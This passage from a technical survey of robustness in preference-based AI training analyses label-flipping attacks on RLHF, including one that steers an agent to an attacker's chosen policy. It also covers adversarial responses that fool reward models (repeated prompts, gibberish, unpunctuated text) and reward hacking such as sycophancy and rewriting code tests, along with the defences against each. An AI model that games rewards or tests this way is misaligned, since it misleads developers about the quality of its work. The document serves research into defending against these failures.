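If the learner considers only the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the ordinary average, the first term becomes 4.5 times as large and the second 20 times as large. Guarding against rare failures thus makes the guarantee more sensitive to flipped labels. In simulations of four attacks, the weighted method consistently had lower regret than its unweighted version.

### Turning preferences into rewards

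These online methods are specialised algorithms. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) introduced a way to keep an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and change only the source of its rewards. The preference-to-reward interface (P2R) stands between the algorithm and the annotators:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed reference.
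2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, return the stored estimate if there is one.
3. Otherwise, check all the reward functions that are still consistent with earlier comparisons. If they nearly agree on the difference in reward between τ and τ₀, return that difference without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, have annotators compare τ with τ₀ m times. Let o be the share of comparisons that τ wins. Return the reward difference at which Bradley–Terry predicts this share, log(o / (1 − o)), limited to the possible range.
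5. Store the estimate and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

Most requests end at step 2 or 3, so the algorithm may try many more trajectories than the annotators compare. Ending early also gives flipped labels a lasting effect, because the interface never rechecks a stored estimate, and a badly wrong estimate can eliminate the true reward function at step 5.

### An attack on the interface

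Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, designed an attack that makes an agent using P2R learn a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker intercepts the comparison results and leaves them unchanged for any trajectory the target policy could have produced. For any other trajectory, the attacker replaces them with random results that make the trajectory's reward look like zero. The target policy then has the highest apparent reward if its true reward is above zero.

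Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's policy ends up close to the target policy. As the attack succeeds, the agent also produces fewer trajectories that the attacker needs to manipulate. The proof requires a reference that either is a trajectory the target policy could produce or has a true reward of zero.

The test used an 11-by-11 grid and five-step episodes. The average rewards were 0.8 for moving right, 0.7 for up, 0.5 for staying, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for down. Annotators compared single moves instead of whole episodes, and the reference was a move down from the centre. Without an attack, the agent learned to move right. Under attack, it learned to move down, the worst of the five actions.

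This attacker had no limit on the number of changes per trajectory. A move to the right should beat the reference in σ(0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 65% of comparisons. The attack lowers this to σ(0 − 0.2) ≈ 45%, so it has to change at least 20% of the results for that move.

### A defence that raises every average

For the defence, Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can flip at most C of the m comparisons for each trajectory. There is no limit on the number of trajectories it can attack. The defended interface, R-P2R, replaces the average comparison result o with

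o + γ(1 − o), where γ = C/(C + m).

This is the same as adding C wins to the record, since the result equals (mo + C)/(m + C). With m = 100 and C = 10, γ is 0.091. If flips lower a true average of 0.60 to 0.50, the defence raises it to 0.545, which recovers a little under half of the loss.

The interface raises every average so that the agent will still try behaviour that an attacker may have made look bad. It raises all of them because it cannot identify the ones the attacker changed. The table shows three trajectories under the same settings.

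| Trajectory | True average | After the attack | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with ten wins turned into losses | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| Slightly worse, left alone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.591 |
| Poor, with ten losses turned into wins | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.636 |

The best trajectory still ranks last. As the paper notes, the formula never changes the order of the averages, so it can't correct a ranking that the flips have reversed. It also moves the third average further from its true value. Extra exploration can't correct the stored estimates either, because R-P2R doesn't request new comparisons for a trajectory it has already scored.

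Even so, Yang and colleagues prove that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy under any attack within the budget. The proof relies on a very large m. One of its two conditions is that m be at least a certain multiple of C, about 1.6 million in the grid world. The attack can therefore shift a plain average by at most C/m, which is less than one part in a million. The adjusted average can be off by almost twice as much when the attacker turns losses into wins. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the adjustment to a plain average of the same number of comparisons.

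### The scale of the grid-world test

In the test of the defence, the attacker turned C wins into losses for every queried move except down. The table gives the results over 25 million moves.

| Interface | Attack | Optimal moves | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-P2R | Yes, within the budget | 24,429,701 | 97.72% |
| P2R | No | 24,429,805 | 97.72% |

The difference is only 104 moves. But the paper sets m and C by formula, and its stated settings make the attack extremely weak. The formula for m is

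m = 256 D ln(4D/δ) / (ε₀²s²),

where D = 605 measures the complexity of the reward functions, δ = 0.01 is the accepted probability of failure, ε₀ = 0.0025 is the required precision and s = 0.196 is the smallest slope of σ over the range of rewards. This gives about 8 trillion comparisons for each queried trajectory. At one comparison per second, a single trajectory would take an annotator about 250,000 years.

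The attacker's budget is

C = 8√(D ln(4D/δ)) / (ε₀s),

or about 1.4 million flips per trajectory. That is fewer than two in every ten million comparisons. It also equals √m/2, the standard deviation of the number of wins when honest annotators are evenly split, so the attack was no larger than ordinary random variation.

Such an attack could hardly have changed what the agent learned, with or without the defence. To make a move right look worse than a move up, the attacker would have to lower the average for a move right from 64.6% to below 62.2%. This would take about 186 billion flips per trajectory, 130,000 times the budget. The defence was equally slight, since γ was also below two in ten million.

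The test shows that R-P2R learns as well as P2R when both the flips and the adjustment are negligible. It does not show that the adjustment protects the agent, and Yang and colleagues report no run of ordinary P2R against the same limited attack. The attack that succeeded against P2R changed at least 20% of the results for moving right, about a million times the share changed in the test of R-P2R.

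## Adding a worst-case adversary to the training objective

Mandal and colleagues' method considers the worst case only at the end, when it chooses a policy. Adversarial training includes a worst case in every training step. The designers add an opponent, the training adversary, that raises the model's loss as far as its limits allow, and the model learns to keep the loss low anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, give the standard objective as

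min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input, y is its correct output, θ are the parameters of the model f, and L is the loss. In the inner problem, the training adversary chooses a perturbation δ from the allowed set T(x). In the outer problem, training adjusts θ.

Adversarial training gives robustness only to the kinds of change the adversary is allowed to make during training. In preference learning, the adversary may change the labels, the agent's observations or the reward model's parameters. Each choice protects against a different kind of failure, and only the first deals directly with corrupted labels.

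### The worst K label flips

With the cross-entropy loss, the training adversary can find the most damaging flips without a search. Flipping a label changes the pair's margin from m to −m, so its loss changes by

ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m,

because 1 + e^m equals e^m times 1 + e^(−m). A flip therefore raises the loss by exactly the margin, and lowers it if the margin is negative. An adversary with K flips picks the K largest positive margins, and the total loss becomes

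Σ ℓ(m_i) + the sum of the K largest positive margins.

The same formula holds for DPO with its own margin.

Suppose four labels have margins of 3, 2, 1 and −2. Their losses are 0.05, 0.13, 0.31 and 2.13, for a total of 2.62. With K = 1, the adversary flips the label with margin 3, which raises the total to 5.62.

Training then shrinks that margin. Once it falls below 2, the adversary switches to the second pair, and so on. If the reward model can set every margin freely and each of N pairs has one label, all the margins settle at log((N − K) / K), which is log 3, or 1.10, in this example. Without the adversary, they would grow without limit. The margins would also settle at 1.10 if each label had a 25% chance of a random flip, so in this simple case, preparing for the worst K flips has the same effect as preparing for K random ones.

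### Reversing the least plausible labels

The designers can also replace the inner maximum with a minimum, so that the K flips lower the loss as much as possible. This best-case version reverses the labels with the most negative margins, which are the least likely under the model. In the example, it reverses the label with margin −2, and the total loss falls from 2.62 to 0.62. R3M's outlier terms are a softer form of this, since they also lower the loss on labels that are unlikely under the model.

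The two versions push the margins in very different ways. The table gives the pull on each recorded margin, with K = 1.

| Recorded margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case flip | Best-case flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up 0.05 | Down 0.95 | Up 0.05 |
| 2 | Up 0.12 | Up 0.12 | Up 0.12 |
| 1 | Up 0.27 | Up 0.27 | Up 0.27 |
| −2 | Up 0.88 | Up 0.88 | Down 0.12 |

### Labels that are already corrupted

If a manipulator has flipped the label with margin −2, the best-case version restores the correct label. The worst-case version leaves the false label in place and reverses a correct one, so the model trains on two false labels out of four instead of one. The best-case version is therefore the natural choice for a dataset that already contains flips, as long as the model ranks most pairs correctly.

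The worst-case version still offers a guarantee that the best-case version does not. If the manipulator flipped at most K labels, the correct labels are among the possibilities that both versions consider, so the loss on them lies between the best-case and worst-case totals. Keeping the worst-case total low therefore guarantees a low loss on the correct labels. But the guarantee can be very loose. In the example, the loss on the correct labels is 0.62 and the guaranteed limit is 5.62.

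Neither version corrects the ranking in the ten-pair example after the manipulator flips eight labels on one pair, which leaves every pair with nine labels on one side and one on the other. With K = 8, the worst-case version reduces the margin of each of the nine correct pairs from 2.20 to 1.52 and moves the attacked pair from −2.20 to −1.52. The model still ranks the attacked pair wrongly, but with less confidence. The best-case version reverses eight of the ten dissenting labels, which makes eight pairs unanimous and lets their margins grow without limit. If the attacked pair is one of them, the reversal removes its only honest label.

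Like RIME's filter, the best-case version can reverse honest labels once early flips have shaped the model, so it works better against scattered flips than against early or concentrated ones.

### Distributionally robust versions of DPO

Several methods use distributionally robust optimisation, in which the training adversary can shift the data distribution by up to a distance ρ instead of flipping K labels.

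DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), applies the shift to each pair separately. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the first response. The adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

so it can move the probability by at most s = √(ρq(1 − q)). It always moves against the model's current ranking. By the flip formula, this adds s·|m| to the expected loss, which acts as a penalty on large margins.

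With ρ = 0.04 and q = 0.9, the adversary can lower the probability to 0.84, which reduces the best margin from 2.20 to 1.66. With q = 0.55, it can push the probability below one half, so the best margin is zero and the pair has no influence on the ranking. The allowed shift shrinks to zero as q approaches 1, so this adversary can change almost nothing when a manipulator makes annotators look nearly unanimous.

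*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents two methods that train against shifts in the whole dataset. WDPO limits the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the adversary moves data points on average. KLDPO limits the KL divergence, so its adversary can only change how much weight the existing examples get. Under a KL limit, the worst-case weight of an example with loss ℓ is proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where a smaller τ means a stronger adversary. With τ = 1 in the four-label example, the weight on the label with margin −2 rises from 25% to 70%, so if that label was flipped, the false label has much more influence on training.

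Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), does the reverse, although its name also refers to distributional robustness. Yang and colleagues point out that it is a soft minimum, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. At the same temperature, the label with margin −2 gets only 4% of the weight. Dr. DPO was designed for flipped labels. In the paper's experiments, randomly flipping the labels of 10% or 30% of the pairs made ordinary DPO move away from the reference policy more slowly and perform significantly worse.

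Two other methods address changes in the prompts. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes training robust to a mix of prompts that differs from the training data. *TPO* (2026) combines worst cases over labels, prompts and groups of data. For a fixed response pair, its label adversary gives the margin a finite target, which falls as the allowed uncertainty rises.

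| Method | What can change | Effect on a label that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | Preference probability of each pair | Shifts the estimated preference further against the model |
| TPO | Labels, prompts and group weights | Limits how far the margin grows |
| WDPO | Whole data points | Depends on the cost set for changing a label |
| KLDPO | Weights of existing examples | More weight |
| Prompt-robust DPO | Mix of prompts | No direct protection |
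| Dr. DPO | Weights, chosen to lower the loss | Less weight |

Worst-case training can still help against an attack on the labels. In Yang and colleagues' test with 30% targeted flips, two worst-case methods produced policies closer to the clean policy than plain DPO or any version of trimming did. This is probably because smaller margins keep the policy near its starting point, much as the quadratic penalty did in the same test. That limits how far the attack can move the policy, even though the methods don't identify any false labels.

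### An adversary that changes what the agent observes

*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the PEBBLE loop to train an attacker. The victim is a simulated robot arm that has already learned a task, such as opening a window. At every step, the attacker changes each number the victim observes by at most 0.1, while the real state stays the same. The attacker tries to make the victim carry out a particular behaviour, such as closing the window, whereas earlier attacks mostly tried to reduce the victim's reward. Someone specifies the target behaviour by comparing segments.

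1. **Collect preferences.** Every 5,000 steps, the program asks for labels on a batch of 128 pairs, according to the behaviour that the attacker wants.
2. **Train a reward model** on these labels with the cross-entropy loss.
3. **Train a target policy** with SAC on the learned reward. This policy controls the robot directly, so it can learn the desired behaviour without having to work through the victim.
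4. **Train the attacker** to make the victim's actions match those of the target policy, as measured by KL divergence. A weighting function gives more importance to the states that matter most for the attack.
5. **Collect experience.** In each episode, the disturbed victim acts first, and the target policy takes over at a random point.

The preference labels in RAT are clean because a scripted teacher always reports the correct preference for the attacker's goal. The experiments therefore measure how well an agent withstands false observations, not corrupted feedback.

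The attack was very effective. Bai and colleagues tested it on eight tasks. On each, they tried to make the victim move an object to the wrong place and, separately, do the opposite of its task. The table compares the attack's average success rates with those of SA-RL, an earlier attack that trains the attacker directly by reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Wrong place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
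| RAT | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL, same learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL, true reward for the attack | 63% | 24% |

Most of RAT's advantage comes from the target policy. Without it, the success rate fell from 99% to 22% on Drawer Open and from 84% to 0% on Faucet Open. The success rate also depended on the number of labels. On Drawer Open, it was 66% with 3,000 labels and 97% with 9,000.

### Training the victim against RAT

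RAT-ATLA uses the attack for defence by alternating between training the attacker against the current victim and training the victim under that attack. It follows ATLA, an earlier method that alternates in the same way but uses SA-RL as the attacker. RAT-WocaR directly estimates how much reward the target policy could obtain, without training a separate attacker, and trains the victim to minimise that reward.

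Bai and colleagues tested the resulting agents against RAT, SA-RL and a third attack, PA-AD, which is the one PA-ATLA trains against. The table gives the average return over the three attacks, calculated from the separate results because some of the paper's averages do not match them.

| Task | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 668 | 607 | 560 | 497 |
| Door Unlock | 615 | 559 | 385 | 392 |
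| Faucet Open | 466 | 1,541 | 543 | 466 |
| Faucet Close | 947 | 2,052 | 825 | 579 |

RAT-WocaR beat both earlier defences on all four tasks, by a wide margin on the two faucet tasks. RAT-ATLA beat ATLA on three tasks and lost on Faucet Open. Against RAT, the attack it trained on, RAT-ATLA did better than ATLA on the two door tasks but worse on the two faucet tasks, scoring 442 to ATLA's 610 on one and 1,048 to 1,362 on the other. The results also varied a lot, with RAT-ATLA's return on Door Lock under RAT at 874 and a standard deviation of 444 over 100 episodes.

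Bai and colleagues conclude that their methods substantially improve robustness and that RAT is the stronger attack on robust agents. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because RAT produced the lowest return of the three attacks in only five of the 16 combinations of task and defence. However, RAT is meant to induce a target behaviour rather than minimise return, and the table of defended agents does not report how often it succeeded. The table also includes no undefended agent and no runs without an attack, so it cannot show how much the defences improved robustness or how much they reduced ordinary performance.

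This kind of training teaches an agent to resist false observations, not corrupted feedback. If flipped labels have taught the agent the wrong reward, it will still pursue the wrong goal. RAT-ATLA also gives a manipulator a new target, because preference labels determine which behaviour the training adversary tries to cause. Someone who flipped those labels could make the adversary push towards harmless behaviour, and the victim would then train against the wrong threat. The experiments did not test this attack.

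### An adversary that changes the learned reward

Designers can also assume that the reward model is somewhat wrong and optimize the policy for the worst error. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) allow each response's estimated reward to be too high by up to κ, which can differ between responses. The worst case lowers each reward by its full κ. The resulting policy can be computed without retraining by multiplying each response's probability under the ordinary DPO policy by exp(−κ/β) and then rescaling.

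κ is larger for responses that annotators have rarely compared with others. In a small grid world, the method raised the return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut violations of safety constraints by 73%. In a related test on a 500-million-parameter language model, reweighting left preference accuracy unchanged at 58%. The method protects against missing comparisons more than against false ones. In the ten-pair example, the attacked pair has ten comparisons both before and after the flips, so its uncertainty does not increase.

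*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) perturbs the reward model's parameters instead. Its method, SignCert-PO, is applied during policy training, after the reward model is finished. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and the reward model scores them. A response's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model changes the sign from negative to positive, training reinforces a response that it should suppress.

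The reward model's last layer computes a score as w·h + b, where h is a vector of features and w holds the layer's weights. The training adversary may move w by a distance of at most ε. This can change a response's advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change that can reverse the sign, called the certified radius, is therefore

R = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

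and the worst-case advantage is A(1 − ε/R). SignCert-PO uses this value in place of A. The table shows three responses from a larger group, with ε = 0.2.

| Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Weight, 1 − ε/R | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The first two responses have the same score, but the second has very unusual features, so a small change in the reward model could reverse the sign of its advantage. SignCert-PO then trains the policy to produce that response less often. In practice, the method sets ε from the radii in each batch so that a chosen share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, gets a negative weight.

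The adversary picks a separate change in w for each response. This is more pessimistic than any single reward model could be, but one change shared by all responses would not work as well. Advantages within a group sum to zero for any w, so their worst-case sum is always zero and provides no training signal. If the adversary instead lowers the policy's expected reward, the result is one general penalty that does not depend on which responses have reliable scores.

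### SignCert-PO against reward hacking

Ono and colleagues used a larger model as the true judge, both to label the pairs for training a smaller reward model and to evaluate the final policies. The table gives the share of responses that the judge preferred to reference responses. The third column shows Dr.GRPO, the algorithm that SignCert-PO modifies, and the fourth shows the best of three earlier methods against reward hacking.

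| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | Best earlier method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
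| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest rate in five of the six settings, but only the gains for Pythia 1B and for Qwen2.5 1.5B on instructions were clearly larger than the variation between runs. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time. On Pythia 1B, the ranking of the methods was the same when an unrelated model, Gemma 3, judged the summaries.

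The large gap on Pythia 1B comes mostly from what happens late in training. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% as the policy exploited the reward model. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. A developer who stopped Dr.GRPO at its peak would end only about four points below SignCert-PO's final result, but finding that peak requires a reliable measure of true quality. Ono and colleagues used such a measure to choose each method's settings, picking those with the highest win rate according to the judge.

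SignCert-PO still needs the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. When that penalty was very small (β = 0.001), true quality collapsed with or without the method. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO, though its advantage shrank as the reward model was trained on more preference pairs.

None of these experiments included flipped labels. The radius measures how much the reward model must change to reverse an advantage, so it can identify weakly supported scores. But successful targeted flips can make the model score a bad response far above the others. The response then has a large advantage and, unless its features are unusual, a large radius, so SignCert-PO would rely on the false score. The adversary is also limited to reward models within ε of the learned one. If the flips have moved the weights further than that, the correct reward model lies outside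 the range covered in training the policy.

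## Retraining a reward model on responses that fool it

Developers can search for poor responses that the reward model scores highly, called adversarial responses, and retrain the reward model on them, whereas SignCert-PO leaves the reward model unchanged. This retraining is again a form of min–max training, but here the adversary writes text.

### How reward hacking arises

In reward hacking, training makes the policy more likely to give responses that the reward model scores higher but whose true quality is lower. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys its common forms, such as padding answers, agreeing with users' mistakes, and rewriting a program's tests instead of solving the problem. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and reports severe failures on some patterns across eight reward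 models.

Small scoring errors matter because the policy is trained to get high scores. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest score is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times and changes what the policy writes, until it produces text unlike anything the annotators compared. The reward model's errors on that text can be much larger.

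Researchers who study reward hacking often use a larger model in place of people, as Ono and colleagues do. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this larger model the "gold" reward model.

Reward hacking can happen without a manipulator. But a manipulator who flips labels to promote a bad response deliberately creates an adversarial response, so a method that finds and corrects such responses might also undo the attack.

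### How Adv-RM finds adversarial responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which shares its lead author with R3M. It uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂:

1. **Train an attacker.** A language model learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores low.
2. **Filter the responses.** Keep those that R₁ scores above T(x), the average score of the ordinary policy's responses to prompt x. The attacker's objective must also be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
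3. **Label them by rule.** Pair each remaining response with an ordinary one that R₁ scores above average. Record the ordinary response as preferred and the adversarial one as rejected, without asking an annotator.
4. **Retrain.** Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. **Repeat** the attack on the new reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and the team stopped there.

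The attacker's objective is to

maximise E[R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)], subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x).

Both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is between 8 and 12. Without such a large weight on R₂, the attacker could get a high reward for responses that both models score highly but R₁ scores much higher. For example, a response that scores 5 on R₁ and 2 on R₂ has a difference of 3, while one that scores 1 and −1.5 has a difference of only 2.5. With λ = 10, the reward R₁ − λR₂ is −15 for the first response and 16 for the second, so the attacker is rewarded more for the response with the low R₂ score.

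Disagreement between the models is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is extreme. In a test with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacker's. This is a reason to use disagreement to find training examples rather than subtract it from every reward during policy training.

### Attacks on large reward models

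The team attacked three leading reward models with an attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B. An attack succeeded if a judge preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. The last column gives the result for the better of two other attacks, one that replaces words with synonyms and one that trains a policy on the reward model for too long.

| Reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Best other attack, human judges |
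|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human judges saw 50 samples per method. On Nemotron 70B, they disagreed sharply with Llama 405B, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may also fool language-model judges.

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork rewarded responses that only repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others, so each reward model needs its own search for responses that fool it.

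In the test with a gold model, the team also removed parts of the method. An attempt counted as a success only if R₁ scored the response above average and the gold model scored it extremely low. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. The rate was 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold T(x).

### Effects on policy training

The main benefit came when the team trained policies on the new reward models. With real preference data, training could run for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared (two to three times in the detailed results). Ordinary training had peaked after 80 steps. In the test with a gold model, Adv-RM only slightly improved the best quality reached. Like SignCert-PO, it mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training.

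The retrained model was 84.0% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs are too similar to one another. Further rounds helped little. Two rounds took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary reward modelling and policy training. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts, was also competitive, but policy training was less stable with it.

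A reward model that resists this attacker after two rounds may still be fooled by others. Adv-RM's attacker writes natural language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained an attacker whose words are scrambled in a fixed way before the reward model scores them. Against a Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, the resulting gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the scrambling. Random text scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the reward model doesn't overrate all unfamiliar text. The Skywork model had not been retrained with Adv-RM, and whether that would help against gibberish is untested.

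### Combining several kinds of adversarial training

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) train against small edits to existing text. They treat reward models as text scorers, like the retrievers that find passages relevant to a search query and the rerankers that put those passages in order. All three fail in the same way, when an edit makes a worse text outscore a better one.

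For most types of edit, training makes one change to each response and adds a penalty if the edited text y′ outscores the original y:

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

The three kinds of edit are typing errors and repeated words; token swaps chosen with the model's gradients (HotFlip); and inserted unrelated sentences. Projected gradient descent (PGD) shifts the numerical representation of each token in the direction that raises the ordinary loss. The combined method uses PGD and all three kinds of edit.

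The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. In the first three columns, an attack succeeded if the attacker's edits to a rejected response made it outscore the preferred one. In the last column, an attack succeeded if inserting a sentence into a good response raised its score.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentences |
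|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89% | 93% | 98% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Protection against one attack often carried over poorly to others. No method stopped natural word swaps, in which a language model proposes replacements that fit the context, but the combined method raised the average number of editing steps from 49 to 83. The success rates are high partly because the attacker had up to 512 steps and tried 256 candidates at each. Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, from 63.3% with ordinary training to 62.9% with the combined method.

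Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B policies on 8-billion-parameter versions of the reward models. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the combined method in about 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%, a small but statistically significant difference. The rest were ties. The policies trained with the combined method tended to stay closer to their starting point. Both results are consistent with less reward hacking, but the study had no gold score for detecting when true quality began to fall.

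### Detecting exploitation during policy training

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) keeps the reward model fixed and adds a detector. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two opponents. The Hacker is a language model that seeks high reward without detection. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability, A, that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

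R + 0.5 log A,

minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

The Auditor's positive examples are the preferred responses in the dataset, which the team checks against a separate measure of quality for each task. Its negative examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. The method therefore ranks them by

S = (1 − C) · G.

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, relative to the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected response to the Hacker's and the other from the rejected response to the preferred one. A high S means the Hacker's response gained its score for reasons unlike those that distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one.

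A new policy then trains with the Auditor frozen, on the reward R · A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate and γ is 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploitative ones, while the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a response with an estimate of 0.89 would keep 79% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.21 would keep 4%.

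The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and the helpfulness results come from the same task.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
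| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The fourth row shows that training on the Hacker's responses reduced these behaviours somewhat more than training on Adv-RM's. The larger gain on code came from using the Auditor throughout policy training. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models learned the same biases from their training data and so agree on many exploits. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how much data the two models shared.

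Exploits also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only to game code tests raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. The Auditor's ability to detect exploits transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, but only weakly to or from code.

### Adversarial training for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the final answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one against a generator that rewrites correct steps in mathematical solutions. The generator earns 1 point if the new step is incorrect and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is incorrect and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 point for judging a step correctly and loses 1 for judging it incorrectly. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and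 the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator.

The generator's errors became subtler over time. In an early solution to a problem about rolling a die twice, it miscounted the odd faces. In a later one, it calculated the probabilities for the two possible first rolls correctly but took their plain average instead of weighting them, which gave 1/4 instead of 2/9.

The team tested the reward model, APRM, by using it to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier process reward model, though a simple average of the individual results gives 2.3. Gemma-3-12B scored 86.8% on the MATH500 benchmark after reinforcement learning with APRM as the reward, compared with 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% when only correct final answers were rewarded.

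Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to reasoning steps. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, Adv-RM averaged 59.9% over the five benchmarks, compared with 81.8% for APRM. With GPT-OSS-120B, the averages were 76.1% and 83.3%. Because Adv-RM was designed for whole responses, these results are weak evidence of how well it usually performs.

### What happens when the preference labels are corrupt

Adv-RM can correct poisoned labels if they affected only the first reward model. It can also add new false labels, because its rule always treats the second model's low score as correct. The table shows four possible cases with λ = 10 and a threshold of zero.

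| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's objective | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, promoted by flips in R₁'s data | 2 | −2 | 22 | Rejected, correctly |
| Poor, promoted by flips in both models' data | 2 | 2 | −18 | The attacker avoids it |
| Good, but has a feature that flips taught both models to dislike | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 | Rejected, wrongly |
| Good, demoted by flips in R₂'s data | 2 | −2 | 22 | Rejected, wrongly |

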